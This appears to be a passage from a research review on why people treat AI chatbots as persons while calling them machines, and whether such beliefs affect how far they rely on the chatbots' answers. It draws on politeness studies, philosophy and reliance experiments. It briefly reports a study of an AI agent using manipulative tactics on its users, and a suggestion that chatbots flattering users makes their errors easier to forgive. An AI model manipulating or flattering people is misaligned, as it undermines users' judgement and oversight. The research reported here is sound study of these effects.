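The second set of questions probably doesn't detect anything unconscious, because a person can call a café friendly without ascribing a mind to it, consciously or otherwise. The results were also hard to interpret. Some students met a chatbot called Benji that said it loved animals, and others met one with no name or history. The researchers conclude that Benji's personal touches increased mindless but not mindful anthropomorphism, although the difference was not significant within either of the two styles of appeal they tested. Benji didn't raise more money either, but about 82% of the students offered the full $10 they might win in a raffle, which left little room for any chatbot to do better.

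A more promising design keeps the system the same and changes what people believe about it. In *Attributions of Mind to Humans and AI*, Metzgar presents early results from 23 people who each had 40 spoken conversations in a brain scanner. The researchers labelled some of the conversation partners human and others AI, but all were the same AI. People said more to the partners labelled human and felt more connected to them, but their politeness did not differ detectably between the two.

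With only 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in politeness. It also tested so many features of speech that one or two of the differences it found may be due to chance. Still, participants seem to have cared which kind of partner they had, even though they used much the same manners with both. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) had earlier found that people tried harder to manage the impression they gave when they thought an interviewer was human rather than a computer.

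### How polite people are in practice

People are usually blunt with chatbots. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot. A language model classified the user's tone as blunt in 81.5% of them, neutral in 11.6%, polite in 5.6%, rude in 0.9% and deferential in 0.4%. More than 5.6% of conversations may have included some courtesy, because a single "thanks" at the end of a long, brisk exchange might not have changed the label. Still, Marta, who told her chatbot it had been "so kind", was friendlier than most users.

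*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues, who found that people become less polite to AI as an interaction goes on, and that this happens faster than between humans. It also cites Lumer and Buschmeier, who found that people soften their requests to human partners and are more direct with AI. These differences would be hard to explain if people mindlessly applied the same rules to both, so they apply at most some of the rules some of the time.

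Some courtesy toward AI has a practical purpose. In *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue*, Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner (2026) simulated 18,000 conversations between three language models and users who wanted help with cooking. Prompts that sought engagement produced replies up to 90% longer than the tersest prompts, with up to 38% more pieces of information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Yin and colleagues in English, Chinese and Japanese, in which rude prompts tended to make models perform worse but exaggerated politeness gave no reliable benefit. A user who has noticed effects like these can say please just to get better answers.

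### Hidden belief, habit or courtesy?

Marta's "thank you" could therefore have at least three explanations. She might have a hidden belief that the chatbot has feelings, which she would deny if asked. (Philosophers disagree about whether a belief can be divided in this way.) She might be following a habit, because thanking is what she does at the end of a conversation. Or she might be choosing to be courteous, because it costs nothing, gets better answers or keeps her from becoming a ruder person. A researcher could distinguish these by changing the circumstances:

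| What the researcher does | Hidden belief | Habit | Deliberate courtesy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks why she thanked it | She denies that she meant anything by it | She may not have noticed | She gives her reason |
| Distracts her while she types | She still thanks it | She still thanks it | She often forgets |
| Charges her for each extra message | She sometimes pays to thank it | She stops once she notices the charge | She stops unless her reason is worth the money |
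| Asks her to delete a copy she has finished with | She hesitates | She deletes it | She deletes it |

The last two tests are the most useful because they don't rely on what she says about herself. Neither is conclusive, since someone who hesitates to delete a chatbot or switch off a robot may only be worried about losing something useful.

Deliberate courtesy can't explain the results of the original politeness experiment if the participants' denials were sincere. It better explains why modern users are polite, because most of them know when they are being polite. But P20, the student who distrusted the "mathematical framework", felt bad about being rude to it, which suggests a less deliberate reaction. People can feel uncomfortable about breaking a rule of manners even when there is nobody to offend.

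Overall, habit explains the evidence best. It explains why people might be as polite to a partner they believe is AI as to one they believe is human, yet feel less connected to the AI. It is also consistent with politeness fading as people learn that nothing happens when they leave it out. A hidden belief that AI is a person could produce some of the same behaviour, but it isn't needed to explain the results of any of these studies. So an observer who sees Marta thank her chatbot learns very little about what she thinks it is.

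The original experiment would be easy to repeat with a current chatbot. Researchers would plant errors in some of its answers, then have half of the participants rate the answers in the chat window and the other half on a separate form. If the participants using the chat window reported fewer errors, companies that collect feedback that way would be underestimating how often their systems make errors.

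## Are the contradictions confusion, pretence or a useful strategy?

Philosophers and psychologists have at least six explanations of why someone might call an AI system a machine and then treat it as a person. Some of these explanations imply that the person is confused, and others imply that there is no contradiction. Habit explains much everyday politeness, but it is less clear that habit could lead people to excuse a system's errors and keep relying on it.

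Suppose Marta is using a chatbot to do her accounts and tells her sister that it is "basically a calculator". The chatbot adds up a column of receipts wrongly and apologises when she points this out. She types, "Don't worry, I'd forgive a friend for that", gives it the next column and copies the total onto her tax return without checking. She would probably have thrown away a pocket calculator that got a sum wrong. Her kind words do no harm in themselves, but it matters whether they led her to skip the check, because the total on her tax return might be wrong.

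### Divided belief

Marta may hold both beliefs and use them for different tasks. In 1982, the philosopher David Lewis gave an example from his own life. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but he used different ones in different situations and didn't have to combine them. When he did, he changed his mind about the directions.

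Philosophers use the term "fragmentation" for holding separate, sometimes contradictory sets of beliefs that guide different decisions. Andy Egan argued that fragmentation can be useful to people because they pick up many beliefs automatically and can't check them all. A false belief that guides only a few decisions does less damage than one that guides all of them.

If Marta's beliefs are fragmented, a column of figures makes her think of the chatbot as a calculator, and an apology makes her think of it as a friend who deserves another chance. She should give up one of these beliefs once somebody makes her compare them. But P20, the student who distrusted the "mathematical framework", compared two such beliefs unprompted and kept both. Right after telling Viana and colleagues that the chatbot was a robot, P20 added, "I still feel like I have to respect it". Fragmentation is also too easy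 to apply after the fact, because researchers can attribute any change in behaviour to another fragment unless they predict which situations will bring up which belief.

P20 may instead have one belief and a reaction that doesn't fit it. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) discusses visitors to the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim. They believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, but some cling to the sides. Gendler puts their reaction into words as "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!" She calls it an "alief", a bundle of perception, feeling and impulse that a person's surroundings or thoughts set off by association. Her *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* adds that the tendency to react this way can be innate or come from habit.

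Gendler argues that an alief is different from doubt. A man who shrieks at the slime in a horror film doesn't leave the cinema thinking he was lucky that it stayed on the screen. An alief is also different from forgetting. Gendler once left her wallet at home and had to borrow cash. While she explained this to the lender, she was searching her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. These people aren't deceiving themselves either, since they readily say what is true when asked and would bet on it.

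In Marta's case, the chatbot's apology resembles a friend's, so it sets off warmth and an urge to reassure. Reminding her that the chatbot is a machine would change little, because she already agrees. Gendler gives the similar example of people who set their watches five minutes fast and still hurry, even though they know the watch is wrong.

Kwong (2012) objects in *Resisting Aliefs* that ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Likewise, Marta may believe that kindness is a good habit and want to keep it up. Alief also explains automatic reactions, such as a flinch, better than it explains decisions. It could account for what Marta typed in the moment, but she had time to think before she copied the second total onto her tax return.

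### Pretence

Marta may not be contradicting herself. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that people who talk to chatbots are usually playing a game of make-believe, in which the software is a prop and the chatbot is a character. ELIZA, for instance, played a therapist called DOCTOR. It would be irrational to believe both that DOCTOR was a person and that it wasn't, but someone could rationally imagine that it was a person while believing that it wasn't, as people do with characters in a play.

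Mallory uses this idea to defend Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked him to leave the room. If she had really taken DOCTOR for a person, she would presumably also have thought she was one of the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mainly interested in her relationships. She might have worried about switching the computer off at night. Nothing in Weizenbaum's story suggests she thought any of this.

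Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, make a similar argument about robots. They describe a Danish woman meeting a robot that said "Cheers!" in English. She laughed, lifted her glass and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and couldn't drink with her. She then turned to a companion and spoke Danish in front of the robot, which would have been very impolite in front of a person.

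Clark and Fischer think Beth was treating the robot as a depiction, like a statue or a puppet. Someone who points at Michelangelo's *David* can truthfully say "that is marble" about the raw material, "that is a statue" about the depiction and "that is David preparing to fight Goliath" about the person depicted. Similarly, Marta's "calculator" could refer to the software and her "friend" to the character.

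An experiment by Kahn and colleagues shows how this could produce answers that look contradictory. They had 90 children and teenagers spend 15 minutes with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said Robovie had feelings and 89% said a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. Clark and Fischer point out that "Robovie" can mean either a character, which might have feelings, or a machine, which someone could sell. But when the researchers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% wouldn't commit to yes or no, and some said it was in between. These participants may have been unsure what Robovie was.

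People who watch a play can be horrified when Hamlet kills Polonius, but they don't call an ambulance for the actor. If Marta is only pretending, she should be just as good at separating the story from real life. She can be kind to the character, but she should still check the next column as carefully as she otherwise would. Pretence explains what she typed much better than it explains the unchecked total.

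People may also find it harder to keep the two apart with a chatbot than at the theatre. Clark and Fischer note that a robot's character can do real things. When the humanoid robot Asimo kicks a ball, the ball moves, and when Marta's chatbot produces a total, that number goes on her tax return. Mallory allows for this, because people can use make-believe to learn about the world. Someone who pictures Italy as a boot can use that to find a town on the map. Mallory even thinks that asking a pocket calculator a question is make-believe, since the calculator doesn't understand numbers. People can rely on its answers because they consistently match the correct ones. But pretending that a chatbot is a friend doesn't tell Marta how often its answers are correct.

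The main objection is that some people aren't pretending. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) distinguishes "ironic" attributions of a mind, such as those readers make about characters in a novel, from "unironic" ones, which people would stand by if asked. The paper argues that role-play is psychologically unstable when companies design a system to seem human. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, seems not to have been pretending when he concluded in 2022 that the company's LaMDA model was conscious and sought legal representation for it. The paper also cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in 70 countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious.

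Mallory concedes that some users are deluded, but argues that make-believe is a more plausible explanation than mass delusion. A user could also have an alief or be following a habit. What users do outside the conversation may help distinguish these explanations. *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions* (Krueger and Roberts, 2024) considers what users imagine an AI is doing when they aren't looking at it. A user who jokes that her chatbot must be asleep is probably pretending, but she probably isn't if she waits until morning to write in case she wakes it.

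### Desires and evolved reactions

People may also ignore what they know because they want something else to be true. 4TU.Ethics' *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 blog post from an ethics centre of four Dutch universities, argues that understanding how chatbots work is necessary but won't protect people from harmful attachment to them, because the problem is often what people want rather than what they know. Its title is a phrase the French psychoanalyst Octave Mannoni used to describe disavowal, which means acknowledging a fact and carrying on as if it weren't so. For example, someone who thinks astrology is nonsense might still be cheered up by a good horoscope.

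Marta is just out of hospital and doing her accounts alone. Perhaps she wants company more than a correct total, and checking the chatbot's work would spoil the company. If so, another explanation of how language models work wouldn't change her behaviour, but a visit from her sister might. Unlike pretence, this account explains why she might avoid checking even though she knows she should.

It is hard to find evidence of the desire that doesn't come from the behaviour it is meant to explain. Without such evidence, a researcher could attribute any lapse to a hidden wish and take the person's denial as further proof. To avoid this, researchers could measure people's loneliness first, then test whether lonelier people excuse more errors. The post's opening example, Weizenbaum's secretary, doesn't show whether the desire explains the behaviour.

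In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) traces the reaction to human evolution. For most of human history, anything that could hold a fluent conversation had a body that could be hurt and had to keep itself alive. Masks, puppets and writing separated some of the signs of a person from the body, but there was always a person behind them. Chatbots are the first things to hold a sustained conversation without a person behind them.

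Macrine argues that the brain constantly guesses at the causes of what it perceives, and very strongly expects fluent speech to come from a living speaker. Learning that a chatbot has no inner life changes what people say about it but doesn't weaken this expectation, so they still feel that somebody is there. Macrine concludes that they aren't being irrational, because their brains are working normally in an environment that has changed. She wants to explain deeper reactions, such as apologising to a coding assistant for unclear instructions, rather than saying please and thank you, which she puts down to convenience or habit.

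Macrine also proposes a test in which participants would use two versions of one language model, one text-only and one that speaks aloud and calls itself "I". All participants would first confirm that neither version has an inner life. Researchers would then measure how quickly they corrected or excused an error, what they disclosed and whether they followed advice. Macrine predicts that people will describe the two versions alike but trust the speaking one more. Her prediction would be undermined if their behaviour matched their stated beliefs instead, or didn't differ between the versions. If she is right, Marta should forgive an error more readily after a spoken apology than after a message that reads "Total corrected".

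The evidence is mixed. Macrine cites an experiment with 2,165 people in which adding a synthetic voice to a language model made it seem more human and made its information seem more accurate. But these are people's judgements of the system, so they don't show people acting against their beliefs. In an experiment by Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, a more human-like chatbot changed people's ratings more clearly than their choice of words, which is weak evidence against her view.

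If the expectation were as strong as Macrine describes, it should also affect nearly everyone, but Beth's two companions kept their distance from the robot that toasted her, and most people are blunt with chatbots. Macrine argues that people become more susceptible with experience, partly on the evidence that frequent ChatGPT users are more inclined to think it conscious. But people who already feel that it is conscious may use it more for that reason.

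### Switching in order to predict, or to cope

Switching between framings can be sensible if each is good for something. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of nature, for example to predict that a phone will stop working if it falls in the bath. The design stance relies on the assumption that a thing will do what its makers built it to do, so pressing the equals key will produce a total. The intentional stance involves treating the thing as having beliefs and goals, and working out what it would be rational to do given those. Dennett's example was a chess computer. Nobody could play against it by tracing its circuits, but a player can do well by assuming that it wants to win.

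These stances are methods of prediction, so people don't contradict themselves by using more than one. Marta can take the design stance when she wonders why an old conversation has disappeared, and the intentional stance to predict how the chatbot will respond to an awkward question. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* goes further and argues that language models may really have something like beliefs and desires, to a limited degree. It treats these as "shallow" concepts, which depend less than others on how a system works inside. If that is right, a chatbot could be a statistical program and also believe, in this shallow sense, that Marta's receipts come to £412.

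Whether Marta should treat the chatbot as a friend depends on what she is trying to predict. A friend who got a sum wrong because she was tired will do better after a rest, and one who apologises will probably take more care next time. If the chatbot's apologies are a poor guide to how it will do on its next sum, Marta is wrong to treat it as a friend when predicting its arithmetic, even if doing so helps her predict its tone.

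Macrine objects that the intentional stance works reliably only when something stable lies behind the behaviour, as a body does in living things. Dennett came to worry about chatbots, which he called "counterfeit people". A simpler objection is that people may not choose a stance by how well it predicts behaviour. Marta forgave the chatbot because it apologised, and she wasn't trying to predict anything.

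Viana and colleagues think that people switch framings to cope with a tool they distrust. In their account, a user notices a risk after a failure, does something to reduce it, and then finds a reason to accept what remains. Each new failure restarts the cycle. Thinking of the chatbot as a machine keeps P20's expectations realistic, and thinking of it as a person makes the constant correcting easier to bear. Viana and colleagues also suggest that people forgive an error more easily if they see it as a human mistake, particularly when the chatbot flatters them. If they are right, Marta calls the chatbot a friend because it lets her carry on with her accounts.

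Viana and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that contradictory ideas are "what makes continued use possible". Only 20 of the students switched between framings, so at least 15 kept using language models without any sign of switching. Efficiency, which 29 students mentioned, is a simpler reason to continue. Viana and colleagues didn't test their proposal about forgiveness, and they acknowledge that interviews are poorly suited to detecting effects people are unaware of.

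Viana and colleagues' suggestion that the switching is always deliberate is also doubtful. P11, who pleaded with a chatbot to stop repeating its errors, seems to have lost patience rather than adopted a strategy. Viana and colleagues warn that designers who impose a single view of the system may take away what helps users tolerate its flaws. Losing this help could improve oversight, since users who tolerate fewer flaws may check more answers.

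### Telling the explanations apart

A bet would help to show whether Marta's forgiveness affects her judgement or only her manners. Right after the chatbot apologises, a researcher could offer her £20 if its next total is correct, or £20 if she draws a winning ticket from a bag of 100. The researcher would then vary the number of winning tickets, n, until she didn't mind which bet she took. At that point:

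P(next total is correct) = n / 100

If she is indifferent when 90 tickets win, she thinks the chatbot has a 90% chance of being right. The researcher could make the same offer to other users whose chatbot corrected its mistake without apologising. The table shows what each explanation seems to imply.

| Explanation | Would the apology raise her estimate? | What would change her behaviour? | Is she irrational? |
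|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Yes, while she has the "friend" belief in mind | Comparing her two beliefs | Somewhat |
| Alief | No | Practice and new habits | Her belief is fine, but her reaction doesn't fit it |
| Pretence | No | Facts would add little, since she knows them | No |
| Desire | Probably not, if her knowledge is intact | Getting what she wants elsewhere | Arguably, since she ignores what she knows |
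| Evolved response | Yes, especially if the apology sounds human | A less human-like system | No, according to Macrine |
| Dennett's stances | Only if apologies really do predict better sums | A record of the system's errors | Not if each stance predicts well |
| Coping | No | Less pressure to use the system | Not if it serves her purposes |

The bet can test only what Marta expects of the chatbot's arithmetic, because no payout could depend on whether somebody is really there. More than one explanation can also be true. Marta might have started by pretending and developed a habit that now works like an alief.

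None of the studies described so far offered anyone such a bet, so we can't tell from them which explanation is best. Pretence and alief are enough to explain Marta's kind words. P20 didn't choose to feel bad about being rude, which may favour alief, but pretence can also produce feelings people don't choose, as when they cry at plays.

Marta may have left the total unchecked because checking is tedious, not because she treats the AI as a friend. Norman's calculator users also preferred to avoid extra thinking. Before attributing the unchecked total to Marta's framing, a researcher should find out whether she would have checked one from a spreadsheet.

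### Is it anyone's fault?

If some users do hold false beliefs about chatbots, they may have a good excuse. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, starts by listing ten attitudes that the sentence "this chatbot is conscious" might express. In five of them, the speaker doesn't believe it:

- A company may hint at it to attract customers. Replika's makers advertise a companion that "cares" but say on another page that it isn't sentient.
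- A person answering a survey may give the answer that seems expected.
- A member of an online community may say it out of loyalty.
- A user may be imagining it for fun.
- Someone may treat it as true for practical purposes, for example as a precaution against mistreating a conscious being.

Peters's sixth attitude is "in-between belief", a term from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. A user might sincerely say that chatbots are conscious but link them with "unaware" in a quick word-association test. It would be misleading to say either that she believes this or that she doesn't. The remaining four attitudes are full beliefs: one that responds to evidence, one that bias protects from evidence, and two kinds of delusion.

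This list is a good reason to read surveys carefully. Peters writes that most participants in recent studies claimed that ChatGPT was conscious, citing Colombatto and Fleming. But according to *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, about two-thirds of Colombatto and Fleming's participants gave a probability above zero that it was conscious. That includes anyone who thought it very unlikely, so there may be far fewer claims of consciousness to explain.

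For those who do, Peters borrows the idea of "epistemic innocence" from the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti. An irrational belief is innocent if it significantly helps a person learn, remember or reason, and no less irrational belief available to her would bring the same benefit. A less irrational belief might be unavailable because she can't form it, would find it too painful to give up the old one, or can't make sense of the alternative.

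Peters thinks that two groups can meet these conditions. People who know little about AI may be unable to understand how a machine could talk like this, and believing that it is conscious gives them the confidence to explore it. Vulnerable people, such as the bereaved or isolated, may be encouraged by a listener who seems to understand to retell their life stories, which helps them maintain their memories and sense of self. Peters doesn't excuse people who know roughly how chatbots work but believe they are conscious because that is more entertaining, or technical experts who understand the evidence but ignore it.

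Marta's belief that the chatbot is conscious could be blameworthy or innocent. She knows enough to call it a calculator, so Peters would blame her if she believes it is conscious only because that makes her accounts less dull. The belief may be innocent if she has nobody else to talk to after her illness and it helps her make sense of what happened. Her excuse then seems to depend on how much comfort the belief gives her. Peters answers that comfort counts only if it helps her think or learn, but in practice it would be hard to separate the comfort from the help with thinking or learning.

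Mallory would say that most users have no false belief to excuse, but *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that treating chatbots as fiction doesn't resolve the ethical concerns about them. Peters acknowledges that delusions can do people far more harm than good, and even an innocent belief could lead Marta to accept a wrong total. Peters also places some of the responsibility on developers, because the more human-like they make their chatbots, the harder it is for users to form a more accurate belief, and the more of those users will be innocent.

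## Do beliefs about what an AI is predict how far people rely on it?

If Marta believes her chatbot is conscious, that matters for oversight only when it changes what she does, such as whether she checks its totals. Experiments suggest that this belief has little effect on reliance, at least when people ask factual questions. Beliefs about how intelligent a system is predict reliance much better than beliefs about whether it can feel.

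### Intelligence, experience and advice

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested whether beliefs about ChatGPT's mind predict reliance on its answers in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries has more people, such as Colombia or Germany. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it. Before or after this task, they rated from 1 to 100 how conscious ChatGPT was, and also rated how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ten of these concerned intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as happiness and fear.

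On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 for intelligence but 12 for experience, and 43% gave it the lowest possible rating for consciousness. The advice differed from their own answer on 39% of the questions, or about 15 of the 40, and they switched in 58% of those cases.

People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often. Among those who thought it had almost no capacity for experience, a 10-point higher intelligence rating was associated with about three more switches per 100 disagreements. Higher ratings for experience were associated with slightly fewer switches. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional adviser to be volatile or biased.

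Ratings of consciousness had a correlation of -0.10 with switching, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or -1 means a perfect one. The researchers started with a target of 200 participants, found the result inconclusive and recruited more, which makes an ordinary significance test unreliable. They therefore also compared how well each hypothesis explained the data, and found the results about 50 times more likely if consciousness ratings had no relationship with switching than if the two rose together. They could not tell whether there was no relationship or a slightly negative one. People's idea of consciousness seems to mix intelligence with experience, so the effects of those two beliefs may have cancelled out.

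The study measured reliance but can't show who relied too much. The advice actually came from earlier participants, who were right 62% of the time, while the people receiving it were right 63% of the time on their own. This implies that when the two disagreed, the advice was right about half the time, so someone who always switched would have done about as well as someone who never did. Participants' accuracy hardly changed, and people who happened to get better advice were no more willing to take it.

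The ratings may not have caused the switching, because someone who likes new technology might both think highly of ChatGPT and follow its advice. Beliefs about experience could also matter more when people ask about a relationship than when they ask about Colombia. But the people who used companion apps such as Replika most often gave higher ratings for consciousness and took less of the advice about populations.

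### Stated trust and actual reliance

At the end of the experiment, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice. People who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't take more of its advice. A researcher with only the questionnaire might have concluded that believing an AI is conscious makes people rely on it.

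Stated trust was still informative. General trust had a correlation of 0.41 with switching, and trust in ChatGPT on this particular task had a correlation of 0.58. It may seem odd that consciousness ratings rose with trust, and trust rose with switching, but consciousness ratings didn't rise with switching. However, moderate correlations don't have to combine in this way. If c is the consciousness rating, t is general trust and s is switching, the correlation between c and s can fall anywhere in this range:

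r(c,s) = r(c,t) × r(t,s) ± √[(1 − r(c,t)²)(1 − r(t,s)²)] = 0.10 ± 0.88

The observed correlation of -0.10 is well inside that range. The same three correlations imply that among people who reported equal trust, those who thought ChatGPT more conscious switched less (a correlation of about -0.23). If Marta and her sister give the same answer on a trust survey but only Marta thinks the chatbot is conscious, Marta probably relies on it less than her sister does, at least for questions like these.

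The correlation of 0.58 may also be unusually high, because participants had just finished the task and could base their answer on how often they had switched. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation and found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. When researchers made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. A company that surveyed users' trust after improving a product could therefore greatly overestimate how much their behaviour had changed.

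Low trust doesn't guarantee low reliance either. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, reported by Silicon Canals, 21% of respondents said they trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although AI use had risen. The respondents may be using AI for things that don't matter much, or checking what it tells them. A researcher would have to watch what they do with its answers to find out.

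### Machines, tools and companions

Researchers have to change people's beliefs to test whether those beliefs cause reliance. Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues did this in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* with three short videos based on Dennett's stances. The machine video explained how a language model generates text, the tool video explained which tasks the model suits, and the companion video described it as a social partner with intentions. All three had the same narrator, introduction and conclusion.

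In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video, then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities. Only the companion video raised these ratings. Its viewers rated cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, at 5.0 on average, compared with 4.5 in the other groups, and emotional capacities at 2.2, compared with 1.6. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers weren't just repeating what they had heard.

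Seeing more of a mind in the models didn't lead people to report more trust in them. Viewers of the companion video rated their trust at 4.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for viewers of the tool video. But in the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT also reported more trust. General enthusiasm for AI could explain that correlation, since it might raise both ratings without either affecting the other.

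Chen and colleagues measured reliance in a second study in August 2025, with 604 new participants who used language models at most twice a week. Each person answered eight obscure questions with the help of written answers from a fictitious AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. One answer said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, but later said that the government had completely banned it.

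Participants agreed with Theta on 74% to 77% of the questions whichever video they had watched, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. The machine video did make people more wary of contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all four groups, which implies about 64% for the other three. Each person saw four such answers, so the gap is roughly one fewer acceptance for every four people who watched the machine video.

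This is one result from a short task in which participants had little to lose, and Theta contradicted itself far more often than a current chatbot would. The extra caution also had limited value here, because half of the self-contradictory answers were right. Across all groups, participants got about 45% of the questions right whether or not Theta's answer contradicted itself. Contradictions would be a more useful warning if a system produced them mainly when it was wrong.

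Unlike the switch rate, which Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measure separately, agreement also counts people who would have given the same answer alone. Chen and colleagues' participants agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, possibly because they already shared some of the misconceptions. In the experiment about populations, participants switched in 58% of disagreements, but if nobody abandoned an answer the advice supported, their final answers matched the advice about 84% of the time. The agreement figure makes the same behaviour look much more compliant.

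### Being told what an AI wants

Users may care more about whether an AI means them well than about whether it has a mind. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of beliefs about motives on 310 people. They told some participants that a mental health chatbot had no motives, some that it cared about their well-being, and others that it would try to deceive them. Participants then talked to the chatbot for about half an hour. About half of each group used one based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest used a version of ELIZA.

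According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of participants who were told that the chatbot cared believed it, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it was manipulative. The table shows how participants rated each chatbot afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants rated | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative | Told it was caring |
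|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: trustworthy | 4.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3: effective at giving mental health advice | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| ELIZA: trustworthy | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| ELIZA: effective at giving mental health advice | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

What participants were told about GPT-3's motives changed how trustworthy they rated it by more than a point. It made no clear difference to their trust in ELIZA, which they found repetitive and often nonsensical. A favourable introduction seems to raise trust only if the system performs well enough to make it believable. Such introductions are therefore more of a concern with today's chatbots, which are far more fluent than GPT-3.

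The experiment is less informative about behaviour. MIT News describes a feedback loop in which people who thought the AI was caring wrote more positively and got more positive replies, and the reverse for people who thought it was malicious. The study's supplementary data support the negative half better than the positive half. When GPT-3 users thought the AI was manipulative, both their messages and its replies grew more negative during the conversation. When they thought it was caring, their messages showed no significant trend, and its replies grew significantly more positive on only one of two measures. The researchers also grouped people by what they believed after the conversation, so an unpleasant conversation may have caused the negative belief rather than resulted from it.

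Pataranutaporn and colleagues also did not measure whether anyone followed the chatbot's advice. Their closest measure was whether participants said they would recommend it to a friend. GPT-3 users who had heard that the chatbot was caring gave an average rating of 4.8, about a point higher than the other two groups.

A related experiment, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), tested an interface that exposes an AI agent's manipulative tactics to its users. People who saw these disclosures judged the agent less trustworthy and its advice more biased, and the agent changed their views less. But the disclosures affected people's opinion of the agent more than their intention to rely on its advice. It is unclear whether people resisted because they thought worse of the agent's motives or because they could see which tactics it was using.

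### More human-like chatbots

Companies can also influence what users believe about a chatbot through its design. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries each chat with one of four versions of a chatbot about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed, and was warm and informal. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and a neutral, factual style.

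On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants rated the most human-like version of the chatbot 0.4 points higher than the least human-like one, and they sent it more messages. They then decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with real rewards. The average amounts were almost identical for the two versions, and the study was large enough to rule out all but a small difference.

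Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think this is because the human-like design didn't make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent. Their explanation fits the population quiz results. But entrusting points to a chatbot differs from accepting its answers, since someone could expect it to play fairly and still think it is bad at sums. The conversations also lasted only about five minutes, and the researchers warn that the results might differ when people want medical or financial advice.

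The results for stated trust were less uniform. In Brazil, people who used a more human-like version said they trusted AI more, while in Japan, people who used a version with a human-like appearance but a factual manner said they trusted it less. Only about 100 people used each version in each country. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), which covers more than 2,000 interactions by 115 people, reports that a model's warmth affected how much people said they trusted it. People might therefore say they trust a warmer chatbot more without entrusting any more to it.

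An earlier study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggests why beliefs about consciousness have so little effect on behaviour. They asked 1,100 people in ten countries to rate a chatbot after a short conversation, and 75% rated it as conscious. But when asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% of participants mentioned consciousness. They were much more likely to mention how the conversation flowed or how quickly the chatbot replied. Many may have formed a view about its consciousness only when a researcher asked, too late for it to affect what they did during the conversation.

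### How far a changed belief changes behaviour

Beliefs about accuracy probably affect reliance most. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 52 people judged which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. They then saw the answer given by another person or a computer algorithm, and could change their own. The two advisers performed equally well, but participants changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from the algorithm.

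In another of their experiments, 57 people watched one algorithm do better than another. When the two later performed equally, participants still thought the previously better one was more confident and more trustworthy. The researchers didn't test whether participants would also take more of its advice. When the task was to judge the emotion on a face, a separate group saw no overall difference in confidence between people and machines. People seem to defer to a machine because they think machines are good at the task.

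Describing a chatbot as a machine can therefore make people either more or less cautious. Chen and colleagues' machine video explained how a language model produces text, and its viewers became warier of contradictions. The word "algorithm" made people defer more, presumably because they expect algorithms to be accurate. Calling her chatbot "basically a calculator" could likewise make Marta less likely to check its total, because calculators are almost always right about sums, even though she may sound less naive than someone who calls it a friend.

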